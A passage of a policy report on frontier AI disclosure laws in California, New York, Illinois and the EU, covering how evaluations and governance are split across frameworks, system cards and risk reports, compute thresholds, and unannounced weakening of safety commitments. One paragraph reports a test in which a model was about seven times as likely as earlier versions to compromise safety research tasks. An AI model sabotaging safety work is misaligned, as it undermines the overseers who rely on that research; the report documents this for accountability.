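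New York's new office could use its rulemaking power to decide whether evaluations and governance must appear in one document. The same power lets it require developers to send it their frameworks. Another bill from the same sponsor, S. 10456, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. Those standards could specify where the thresholds must appear.

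Illinois has the larger-document clause too. Cooley is a little more cautious about it, writing that existing cards may satisfy "many" of the disclosure requirements. A card may not satisfy the duty to provide the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, because the clause in the Illinois General Assembly's text deems a developer compliant with paragraphs (1) and (2), and the format duty is in paragraph (3). A developer that publishes its card as a PDF may need to add a structured data file, and would then have two files for one report.

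From 2028, the Illinois audit will cover evaluations and governance together. The auditor must report on compliance with the whole section, which contains the framework and the transparency report, and must assess how the company empowers the senior staff responsible. But the audit is annual, so it could appear many months after a release.

The EU Code comes closest to putting governance and evaluation results in one document. Its Model Report covers both the evaluations and the decision to proceed, but the standing division of responsibility stays in the Framework. Under the European Commission's text, signatories may refer in the Model Report to anything they have already given the AI Office, and may link to outside evaluators' reports. They may also write one report for several models if nobody could understand the risk management for one without the others. Some background records need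 not be in one place, as long as the company can compile them when the AI Office asks.

The Code doesn't forbid signatories from filing their Framework and Model Report as a single document. But the Framework has to be final two weeks before the Model Report is due, so a combined document would have to be ready early or appear in two versions.

### Reasons to combine them

A reader who finds "below our threshold" in a system card has to open the framework to learn what the threshold is. That takes a minute, but if the company recently revised the framework, the reader also has to work out which version the testers used. In a combined document, the score, the threshold and the decision would be a few pages apart, and any mismatch would be easier to see.

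A combined document also has one date and one version number, and one executive can sign it. When one team writes a framework in January and another writes a system card in June, both documents can be accurate even though a promised review never took place. An executive who signs for both has a reason to ask whether the review happened. California, New York and Illinois don't require an executive to sign either document, and the only signature mentioned in Illinois's framework section is the lead auditor's.

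### Reasons to keep them apart

The framework and the model report are updated on different schedules. The state laws require developers to review the framework at least once a year, but to produce a new report with every new or substantially modified model. Under the Code, signatories also update the Model Reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If a company describes its governance in 25 pages and releases eight models a year, a one-document rule would make it produce 200 pages on governance, of which 175 would be repeated material.

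Repetition annoys readers and creates a risk for the company. If someone rewords a commitment in a later copy, the company has two versions of a promise that SB 53 obliges it to keep.

A more serious objection to requiring a single document is that it would give developers a good reason to remove their voluntary commitments. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, a Responsible Scaling Policy that it describes as "our voluntary safety policy", and a system card for each model. Readers must find out which document is legally binding, but the separation lets Anthropic make voluntary commitments with less risk of a penalty for breaking its legal framework.

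A one-document rule could also leave a gap. If governance information had to appear only in transparency reports, a company would not have to publish any for models it never releases, since those models need no report. The standing framework avoids this gap because it applies to all of the company's frontier models.

One document can serve several readers if it is well labelled. The Model Documentation Form in the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* gathers technical information "in a single place" and marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers (the companies that build on the model). Some people argue for separate documents because a virologist wants the test results and a state lawyer wants the chain of approval, but this is a weak reason to split them.

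A company does not need a separate framework for each law, because the same people approve its releases even where the laws' requirements differ. METR's sample framework draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on sources that include SB 53, so a company could maintain one standing document for both.

### Incorporation by reference

A developer can get most of the benefits of a single document without the repetition by publishing a short master document for each model, with an index showing where each required item appears. For governance that hasn't changed, the developer cites a specific section of its framework, and the law treats that section as part of the report. This is called incorporation by reference. The EU Code already allows a version of it. The three state laws have no such provision for the transparency report, so a developer subject to them can't assume that a link to its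 framework will count.

Listed companies in the United States have split their disclosures between documents for decades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires an annual report on Form 10-K, which includes business risks and audited accounts. Part III of the form covers directors, executive pay and other governance matters. Many companies write almost nothing there and refer instead to the proxy statement, which shareholders receive before they vote at the annual meeting. The SEC permits this if the company files the proxy statement within 120 days of the end of its financial year.

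SEC Rule 12b-23 limits how a company's report can refer to other documents for required information. The company must identify the document and the exact place in it, and the reference must not make the report incomplete, unclear or confusing. Unless the form allows it, the company can't refer to a document that relies on a third for the information. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify the annual report, and the SEC treats that certification as covering the governance section even when the company files it later.

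Numbered items let an analyst find the same subject in any company's report, but they haven't kept the reports short. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that annual reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013. It traced most of the added length to new accounting and disclosure requirements. A master document for AI models could develop the same problems if every new concern added an item and nobody removed old ones.

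Disclosure rules for AI developers should not copy the delay that company reporting allows. The largest companies must file the 10-K within 60 days of the year's end, but the governance part can come up to two months later. With a similar delay, readers would learn who approved an AI model's release only after the public had been using the model for weeks. A rule should therefore allow a report to refer only to documents that are public on the day of the report.

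Drug companies face a problem closer to that of AI developers, because several regulators want much the same evidence. Applications for the European, Japanese and American markets used to need different arrangements of it. In 2000 the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation agreed on the Common Technical Document, which has five modules:

1. forms and other material that differ by region
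2. summaries and overviews of the evidence
3. the medicine's quality and manufacture
4. laboratory and animal studies
5. studies in people

The second module is the most useful model for an AI disclosure rule. In it, the company argues from the evidence in the later modules to a conclusion about benefits and risks, so an expert reviewer can read the argument first and then check any part of it against the underlying study. An AI developer could similarly put a few pages of reasoning before its test reports and framework. Material that differs by state, such as New York's list of owners, could go in a separate section like the first module, so the rest would not need rewriting for each state.

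The medicines system also lets an ingredient maker file confidential manufacturing details with the regulator and authorize a drug company to refer to them without seeing them. Similarly, under the EU Code, a signatory can have outside evaluators tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they received, instead of describing this in the Model Report.

The council says the common format spares companies from rearranging their applications for each authority. That saving is real, but it doesn't show that regulators made better decisions, because putting a poor trial in module five doesn't improve the trial.

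Both systems also depend on a regulator that receives the documents. The SEC keeps dated copies of company filings in a public database, and the US Food and Drug Administration can refuse to review an incomplete application. California developers publish frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites, where nobody checks that a reference leads anywhere. A state that wants to allow incorporation by reference should therefore keep copies itself or set conditions on the developer's own copies. A clause might read:

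A developer may satisfy an item in the report by citing a numbered section of another document. That document must carry a date and version number, must already be public when the developer publishes the report, and must remain available, unchanged, for five years. The document may not refer the reader elsewhere for the same item. The developer is as responsible for the cited section as for the report. The report itself must state the threshold applied to the model, the test result, and who decided to release the model and why.

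The last sentence excludes the facts that readers most need to see together. These facts are specific to one model and take up little space, so a developer gains almost nothing by putting them elsewhere. The 25 pages on committees and reporting lines can stay in the framework.

### Two documents and a hub

A hypothetical large developer publishes a framework in January that requires its chief risk officer to see the full test results and approve each release. In June the company releases a model with a system card that contains detailed test results but nothing about governance. Its transparency hub links to both documents. The table applies three possible rules to this case.

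| Rule | Verdict | Cheapest repair |
|---|---|---|
| One document: "For each model, publish a single document containing evaluation results and governance arrangements." | Fails | Add the governance arrangements to the system card |
| One indexed filing: "For each model, publish a dated index giving the document, version and section for each required item." | Fails, narrowly | Publish a one-page index |
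| Published anywhere: "Publish evaluation results and governance arrangements on your website." | Passes | None needed |

Neither the system card nor the framework meets the one-document rule, because the system card doesn't cover governance and the framework doesn't include the June results. The hub doesn't meet it either, though the company might argue that it is the single document. The hub contains only links, and if links were enough, the company's home page would also qualify.

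The hub comes closer to satisfying the indexed-filing rule, since readers can see where to look, but it fails because it gives no sections or versions and has no fixed date. If the company revised its framework in September, the same link would lead to the new version, and someone studying the June release would read about arrangements that didn't exist then. An index that cited "framework of 15 January, version 2, section 6" would prevent this.

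The company satisfies the third rule, and would do so even without the hub. A reader might need an afternoon to find everything, but the rule doesn't limit how much effort the search can take.

If all three rules also required the company to state who approved this model and on what evidence, the company would fail all of them. Its January framework explains who must approve releases, but it was written too early to record what happened in June. An index would make the omission obvious, because the company would have nothing to enter in that row. Under the third rule, someone would have to search the whole website to confirm the omission. The list of required items therefore matters more than where the items appear, but an index makes it much easier to see whether any are missing.

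The company would probably fail under SB 53 too. It has published its framework, and its system card can serve as the transparency report. But the framework required an approval, so the card should have summarized that step, and a link to the framework doesn't do that. A sentence such as "The chief risk officer reviewed the full results and approved the release on 3 June" would probably be enough.

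### Which laws "require both"

Whether a law counts as requiring disclosure of both evaluations and governance depends on whether both must appear in one document. AGORA's summary of SB 53 lists frameworks and transparency reports together, so a reader could fairly conclude that California requires disclosure of both. A reader looking for one document that contains both in full would conclude that it doesn't.

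| Law, for large developers | Both required somewhere? | Both in the report on the model? | Full governance arrangements beside the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California; New York from 2027 | Yes | In summary: results, and steps taken under the framework | No |
| Illinois in 2027 | No, since the framework duty has not begun | Only if the developer already has a framework | No |
| Illinois from 2028 | Yes | In summary, as in California | No |
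| EU Code: what the AI Office receives | Yes | Yes: results, and how the company decided to proceed | No; responsibilities are in the Framework |
| EU Code: what the public receives | Only where needed to assess or reduce risk | Results and safeguards; the decision is not a listed item | No |

The Illinois entry for 2027 results from the staggered dates, which Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes as two waves. The entry matters little to a developer that already has a California framework.

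The European rows show that a comparison also has to specify who receives the information. The EU would rank first on what regulators learn but below California on what the public learns.

The answer also depends on company size, because the state laws don't require smaller frontier developers to disclose their evaluations or governance at all.

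## When information is spread over several reports and websites

No law yet requires a developer to put everything about a model in one document, so anyone who wants the full account has to find the pieces and work out how they fit together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each run web pages that help with this, but each company organizes its pages differently.

### Where three companies put safety information

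Anthropic lists its system cards, two safety frameworks, risk reports, usage policy and research on a page of its Transparency Hub. As of mid-November, it had last updated the page on 23 July 2026. It publishes the risk reports every three to six months, and they cover its models together. In the first one, from February 2026, Anthropic described system cards as analysing only some dimensions of risk, so a reader needs both kinds of document. The company also runs a trust centre, a privacy centre and two research blogs.

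These documents link to each other fairly well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, issued on 1 September, links directly to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework and the August risk report. But each of those three is on a different host, so a search of any one site would miss some of the evidence. Two of the documents are also long. The card has more than 200 pages, and the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that the risk report has 186, almost all of them new material.

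OpenAI gathers its system cards on a separate site, *Deployment safety*. On 24 November 2026, the site's front page listed eight updates, only two of which had a date in the title. Both concerned GPT-6 Luna in October, and a reader would have to open them to learn whether they described the same change. The page listed no separate card for GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI covers in an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI does give individual sections of a card their own web addresses, so a critic or regulator can cite the exact passage.

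Google DeepMind lists every version of its Frontier Safety Framework with its date, from 1.0 on 17 May 2024 to 3.1 on 17 April 2026, so readers can easily work out which version applied when a model came out. The company puts full test results in safety reports and summaries in model cards. For Gemini 3 Pro, a reader therefore needs both the card and a separate report in which the company applies the framework to the model. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also links to a page in the report on the older Gemini 2.5.

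Some of this spread has good causes. Anthropic said at launch that its hub was a response to the growing number of documentation requirements in different transparency schemes, so governments and other standard-setters share responsibility for the spread. OpenAI summarises outside evaluators' work in its system cards and supports the evaluators in publishing the details themselves, so readers have to find two documents, only one of which OpenAI writes.

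The number of documents is unlikely to fall. In a policy proposal from June, Anthropic (2026) recommended that developers publish a framework, a system card for each new model or major new capability, and a risk report at least every six months.

### Measuring the inconsistency

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) tried to measure how much AI documentation varies. They examined the documents for five frontier models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. When they used software to group names with similar meanings, they found information on how to use a model under 97 labels, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight.

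These numbers describe AI documentation in general better than frontier developers' documentation, because nearly all the documents came from Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model. Varied headings are also a bigger problem for simple software than for people, who can see that "Usage" and "How to use" mean the same thing. The differences in content matter more. Over 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

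The study's second part is an automatic scorecard worth 100 points. Safety evaluation counts for 25, critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks for 20, and training data for 15. Five other sections share the remaining 40. For each item, the system searches the public web, and three language models each label the information found as "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". The majority label is used. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3.

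Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Across all 50 models, the largest losses were 148 points for deceptive behaviour, 124 for hallucinations and 116 for child safety. Each of these items is worth four points per model, or 200 in total, so the models lost almost three-quarters of the available points for deceptive behaviour.

The price is impressively low, but the scores need caution. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human graders, and agreement between the three language models is weak evidence of accuracy because all three read the same search results. If the search misses a document, the models will mark its information as absent, so a developer that spreads its material over many places may lose points for things it has published. The paper also lists 23 scorecard subsections in the text but 36 in the table.

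Like STREAM, the scorecard grades the reporting and not the tests themselves. The paper acknowledges that developers might tailor their reports to score well, but expects comparisons between companies and over time to expose this.

The biggest gap for judging compliance with the state laws is that none of the 36 items covers who approves a release or how the company uses models internally. This may help explain why xAI scored about 80% here but got an F in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which covers governance.

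### Why some cards contain more than others

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied models whose trained parameters anyone can download. They took the 500 most-downloaded ones on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and searched their cards for safety terms from a US government list. All but two models had a card, and about three-quarters of the models had some safety-specific content.

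How much a card contained depended mainly on who made the model. Cards from Meta and Google used more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. Popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of terms. Chae and colleagues conclude that user demand does not produce good documentation and that baseline requirements are needed however popular a model is.

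Counting terms is a crude way to measure depth. A developer that pastes the same safety paragraph into every card would score well on all of them, and the repetition could also make its cards look alike. Many of these models are probably too small for the state laws to cover. Still, even heavily used models had thin cards, which casts doubt on the idea that developers will converge on a common standard without a rule.

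### How scattered information misleads

In the same study, Chae and colleagues left Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen out of their count because the Qwen model cards and licences don't refer to it. They found usage policies for 106 of the 500 models, or 21%. Including the 96 Qwen models would have brought the total to 202, or 40%.

Frontier developers' documents can cause the same error. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded a 17-page model card from Google and a separate 45-page paper that added results from tests of stealth and situational awareness. Anyone who graded only the card would have missed those results.

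Readers who treat two publications as separate sources can also count one test twice, or mistake an updated score for a contradiction. For example, in May 2025 OpenAI launched a Safety Evaluations Hub, which preceded its current site. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes the company as saying that its system cards include the same evaluations. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, the cards gave results when a model launched and the hub was supposed to provide updates.

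Outside reviews can be duplicated too. METR (2026) published two reviews of the same section of Anthropic's February risk report, so someone counting the company's outside reviews could easily record two. The original review covers the report as METR received it, and the updated one covers changes METR expected in the public version. METR recommends the original.

Model names make it easy to attach a result to the wrong version. In a footnote to a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind renamed "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The newer version became "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (05-06)". A researcher who had noted a score for "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" before the change could later mistake it for the newer version's score.

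Developers make similar mistakes themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers one model that the company offers under two names, with extra safeguards on Fable. The card came out on 9 June, and two days later Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Until then, readers would have thought those scores came from the version with fewer safeguards.

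The most serious problem occurs when a company revises a conclusion in a separate document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, compares the model with Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing "very low alignment risk". Three weeks later, in its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models to "low". Someone who read only the July card would rely on a rating that Anthropic had since replaced.

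The August report also raised Anthropic's rating of the chemical and biological risk its models posed in February from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In its February report, Anthropic had overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback on models, where the filters had been off for months. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but to find it, a reader of the February report would need to know that a later one exists.

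Combining documents would not prevent all of these errors. For 16 days, the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. Bad news can also be hard to find in a long document. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, points to a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's reviewers thought Anthropic had reported that result quietly, under a reassuring headline.

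### What would help, and at what cost

The table compares five remedies. The costs are rough estimates, and a law could combine several of the remedies.

| Remedy | Cost | What it fixes | What it doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core list of fields | Low for developers; someone has to agree on the list | Makes omissions visible | Vague or false entries |
| Cross-reference index | About a page per model | Missed items | References to pages that later change |
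| Machine-readable file | Low once a common format exists | Slow comparison across companies; double counting, if each result has an identifier | Errors in the underlying results |
| Stable addresses | Very low | Confusion between versions of a document | Documents that readers don't know about |
| Public register | Staff and a website, paid for by the government or by fees | The need to search many sites; uncertainty about who published what, and when | Poor content |

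**Core fields.** Mamirov and colleagues propose 20 to 30 fields for every high-impact model, including its intended uses and the exact names of its main benchmarks. Before the current laws, *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, argued that when developers choose what their disclosures contain, readers struggle to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". If every developer is given the same fields, readers can easily see which ones were left blank. For frontier developers, the list would also need the facts about thresholds and approvals that the Atlas scorecard leaves out.

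Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows how an index can work. For its question on how Anthropic acquires training data, it names the Claude 4 system card as the most relevant document and quotes the passage, so a reader can check the answer quickly.

References to a web page are less reliable. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes companies' answers to a common set of questions about AI risk in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Anthropic answers several of these questions by naming sections of its Transparency Hub. One of the sections it names is "Information Sharing on Risks and Threats", but the closest title in the July 2026 version of the page is "Information Sharing on Risks". Readers can guess that this is the right section, but they can't tell what it contained when Anthropic answered.

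**Machine-readable files.** A machine-readable file labels each fact so that software can extract it without interpreting prose. Of the three state laws, only the Illinois act requires one, for risk summaries, as Wilson Sonsini notes. For an invented model, one entry might look like this:

```
{
  "model": "Example 3",
  "version_tested": "2026-05-20",
  "result_id": "EX3-BIO-004",
  "test": "virology troubleshooting, 100 questions",
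  "safeguards": "on",
  "score": 62,
  "threshold": 70,
  "threshold_source": "framework version 2, section 4",
  "replaces": "EX3-BIO-002"
}
```

With a few hundred of these entries, a researcher could list every biology test on which a model came within ten points of its threshold, but only if companies use the same field names. If one developer writes "score" and another writes "result", both files are machine-readable, but a simple program can't compare them. A law that requires the format should therefore also require an agency to publish a standard list of field names. Mamirov and colleagues recommend an open format that developers can extend, so a company could add new kinds of tests without breaking the old entries.

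The result identifier in the example would prevent double counting, because a test would keep the same number in the system card, the risk report and the hub. The "replaces" field would show that a newer result exists. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for safety hazards in AI systems, based on the standard numbers that security researchers already give to publicly known software vulnerabilities. Applying it to test results would be a small further step.

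**Stable addresses.** Anthropic has an earlier copy of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at a different address, and that copy's list of changes lacks the corrections of 25 June. Keeping the old copy is useful because it preserves what readers saw at the time, but someone who follows an old link to it may not realise that a corrected version exists.

The simplest solution is to give each version a permanent address, and to add another address that always leads to the latest version. Each old copy should also link to the newer one. This would be especially helpful for documents like Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which says the company may update its cards "from time-to-time". A record of such changes is of little use if readers can't find the version it describes.

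NTIA suggested that the federal government could make AI disclosures easier to find through a register like EDGAR, the SEC's database of company filings. A register is the only one of the five remedies that doesn't rely on the developer's own website. It could also show which companies had filed nothing, which is hard to find out by searching the web.

The OECD's register shows that a shared questionnaire is not enough. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* refers readers to the system cards for GPT-4o and o1, two models from 2024. Those references are more precise than a link to a hub, but they don't cover OpenAI's current models. A register for frontier developers should require an entry for each model and keep its own copy of every document.

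New York could build one fairly easily by adding dated copies of frameworks and transparency reports to the list of developers that its new office must publish.

### Does automated search make a common format unnecessary?

Mamirov and colleagues call their system a "pragmatic middle ground", in which developers keep their own formats and software collects the information. Such software is a strong argument against strict rules on layout. A language model can recognise that 97 different headings cover the same subject, and it can read a 200-page card much faster than a regulator's staff. Search tools and language models have also improved since the study, so prescribing headings and page order by law would create work for developers with little benefit.

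Search is much better at finding information than at proving that it doesn't exist. If a search system finds no biology threshold, the developer may have omitted it, or the threshold may be in a PDF that the search service never indexed. This uncertainty is tolerable in a study that compares 50 models, but it is a serious problem for an official deciding whether to seek a $1 million penalty. Having the developer fill in an index of its disclosures removes this uncertainty.

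Search can't determine which document the developer currently endorses, either. A system that finds both copies of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card could return "low" or "very low", and its answer might change from one week to the next. Dates, version numbers and links to replacements would identify the current document without forcing every company to use the same layout.

A regulator could then use search to check the index. At the Atlas study's price of about six cents a model, it could run a search after every release and compare the results with the developer's entries. If the search found a test missing from the index, or a newer rating than the one cited there, the regulator could ask the developer about that specific test or rating.

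## When a disclosure falls due and how changes are recorded

A developer has no disclosures to index until the law covers it and a deadline arrives. In California, coverage depends on the computing power used to train a model and on the company's revenue.

### Working the California test

Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and another 4 × 10^25 to improve it afterwards. SB 53 counts both toward its 10^26 threshold, so the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. If the developer and its affiliates had $600 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, the developer is also a large frontier developer, even if its parent earned nearly all of that money.

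The law can cover a developer long before the total passes 10^26. AGORA's copy of the act defines a frontier developer as one that has started training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power. If the company planned both stages from the beginning, the law has covered it since training began. If it had released the model after the first stage, it would not have had to publish a transparency report for that version, but it would have to publish one for the improved version.

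The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2027. SB 53 gives it no extra time to publish a framework, although it may not have closed its books by then. Illinois gives a newly large developer 90 days before its audit duty begins, and a similar grace period for the framework would be reasonable.

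### Which models pass the threshold

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, which is above California's threshold, and rates that estimate as high-precision. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is therefore wrong to say that "no current foundation models meet this threshold" and that it is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The article also counts five to eight companies that the law already covers, which seems inconsistent with its claim that no model qualifies.

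The number of models above the threshold is uncertain because developers often don't publish how much computing power they used for training. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10^26 operations, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Its estimates based on test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outside estimates reported in October 2025 put only a few models above the threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In July 2026, the largest known training run in Epoch AI's data was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

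### Are these the right thresholds?

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate computing power before it trains a model, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the experts advising Governor Newsom thought compute thresholds might be the "most attractive option". They cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees, because these could miss important companies.

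The legislature added such a threshold anyway. A California State Assembly committee proposed a revenue test of $100 million to spare smaller startups. A later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the increase to $500 million among several changes made to address opposition to the bill. The revenue test therefore reflects what companies can afford and some bargaining more than how dangerous their models are.

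Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. The Carnegie Endowment notes that DeepSeek's models fell below the threshold, although in US government tests they appeared far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar American models. Conversely, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not assessed as markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

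The threshold will also become outdated. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says the efficiency of training methods often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with 1.25 × 10^25 operations in four years, and the law would not cover the result. Meanwhile, Epoch AI forecast in May 2025 that 10 models would be above the threshold by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A legislature could lower the threshold to cover efficient models or raise it to limit paperwork.

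Another gap involves knowledge distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. The New York State Senate's original bill defined this technique. Neither New York's current definition of a frontier model nor California's counts the larger model's computing power, so a distilled model could be nearly as capable as the larger one and need no transparency report.

Like the FRONTIER Act, the original New York bill defined large developers by their spending, and it set the threshold at $100 million in computing costs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amended act uses California's revenue test instead.

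In its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* review, the California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change these definitions. It has to consider how early and how easily a company can tell that it is covered, and whether outsiders can check. Companies can determine their computing power early and easily, but outsiders struggle to verify it. Only the legislature can act on the recommendations because, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, lawmakers removed an earlier provision letting the attorney general change the definitions by regulation.

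A compute threshold is still the best starting point, since a company needs to know its duties before it trains a model. But an agency should be able to adjust the threshold and to cover models below it that perform like those above it. The law should also require large developers to disclose which of their models exceed the threshold, a requirement missing from all of the state laws.

### What starts the clock

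The three state laws use the same triggers, although Illinois's framework duties don't start until 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted Illinois law kept these triggers.

| Event | What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys a new frontier model | Publish a transparency report | Before or at the same time |
| It deploys a "substantially modified" version | Publish a transparency report | Before or at the same time |
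| A year passes | Review the framework and update it "as appropriate" (large developers) | At least once a year |
| It makes a material change to the framework | Publish the new framework and a justification (large developers) | Within 30 days |

Incident reports and the quarterly summaries on internal use have their own deadlines.

The yearly review is almost impossible to check from outside because a company that reviews its framework and changes nothing doesn't have to publish anything. A dated line on the framework's web page, with the role of the person who led the review, would be enough to distinguish that company from one that forgot to do the review.

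The 30-day period creates a more serious problem. Suppose a company loosens its framework on 1 June and releases a model on 10 June. Its transparency report summarises assessments under the new framework, but the public may not see that framework until 1 July. An official could argue that the old version still bound the company because it was the one on the website, but the act doesn't settle the point. Under a better rule, no change would take effect until the company published it.

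The EU Code is stricter about timing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that signatories must give the AI Office each framework update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

### When is a model "substantially modified"?

SB 53 doesn't define this phrase. It requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they decide when it applies, so each company writes its own trigger. Smaller frontier developers, who don't need a framework, have no published test.

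The phrase suits a product that comes out once a year better than one that changes every few weeks. Suppose a developer updates its model every three weeks, each update adds two points to the model's score on a virology test, and the developer treats a five-point rise as substantial. If it compares each version with the one before, it never has to publish a new report, even though the score rises by about 34 points in a year. If it compares each version with the last one that had a full report, it has to publish a new report at the third update, after nine weeks.

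A developer can make a model more dangerous without further training by giving it new tools, letting it work for longer or weakening a safeguard. The developer could then argue that the model itself is unmodified.

Companies and legislators have tried several definitions:

- Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full reassessment when a model was notably more capable, which it defined as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that also credits better training methods. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements had the same effect.
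- Naver used a sixfold rise in performance as its trigger for early testing, but dropped it in July 2026.
- A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly refers to a comparison of capabilities or risks with a model that the developer has already evaluated.
- The FRONTIER Act would leave the criteria to a federal official.

Anthropic's version had the best structure because it combined a measure of capability with a time limit. The time limit matters when many small changes add up and no single test picks them up. A statute could build on it like this:

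A version is substantially modified if, since the last version with a full report, the developer has increased the computing power used in training by more than 10%, weakened a safeguard, or given the model new tools. It is also substantially modified if its score on a test the developer relies on has risen by at least five points or crossed a threshold since that version. A developer that keeps updating a model must publish a full report at least every six months.

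These numbers are illustrative. A five-point rise on a 100-question test can happen by chance, so companies would sometimes write a report they didn't need. But under the score test, the hypothetical developer would publish about six reports a year instead of 17, and it could add one dated line to a public log for each remaining update.

### How much changes without notice

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how well companies explain changes to their safety frameworks. He collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Seven of the developers had issued at least two labelled versions. He counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences.

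For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. xAI published no account of its four revisions, so the main results come from eight revisions by six other companies. They contained 392 material changes:

| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
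| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or its general subject, but not what changed or in which direction | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing that identified the change | 118 | 30% |

Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve months. Its changelog described the change vaguely, as "adjusting the update cadence". OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, but its April 2025 revision kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

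The headline figure of 64% combines the last two groups. The 30% figure is more reliable because coders mostly agreed on which changes a company had left out entirely but often disagreed about which accounts were too vague.

The study also found that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share falls to just under half of all material changes if the 173 new commitments are included, though a new commitment doesn't necessarily make up for a lost one.

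Companies were vaguer about commitments they had weakened than about those they had strengthened. On the strict measure, their accounts failed to explain 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. If a vague mention counts as notice, the figures are 33% and 30%, so companies mentioned the subjects of both kinds of change about equally often.

Apart from Zhu, all the study's coders were versions of Anthropic's model Claude, so no second person checked the judgments independently. Eight revisions are too few to show whether one style of changelog works better than another. The unexplained share was 60% for revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards, but that comparison also includes too few revisions to support any conclusion about the law. The main rate excludes five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked.

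A company that doesn't announce a change also isn't necessarily hiding it. In most cases the new text was public, and anyone with both versions could have compared them. Comparison is harder when a company replaces a file without changing its version number, which Zhu found nine times. Most of those edits were trivial, but Meta's replacement file of March 2025 narrowed the whole framework to exclude models that merely matched the most capable ones.

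### Anthropic's third Responsible Scaling Policy

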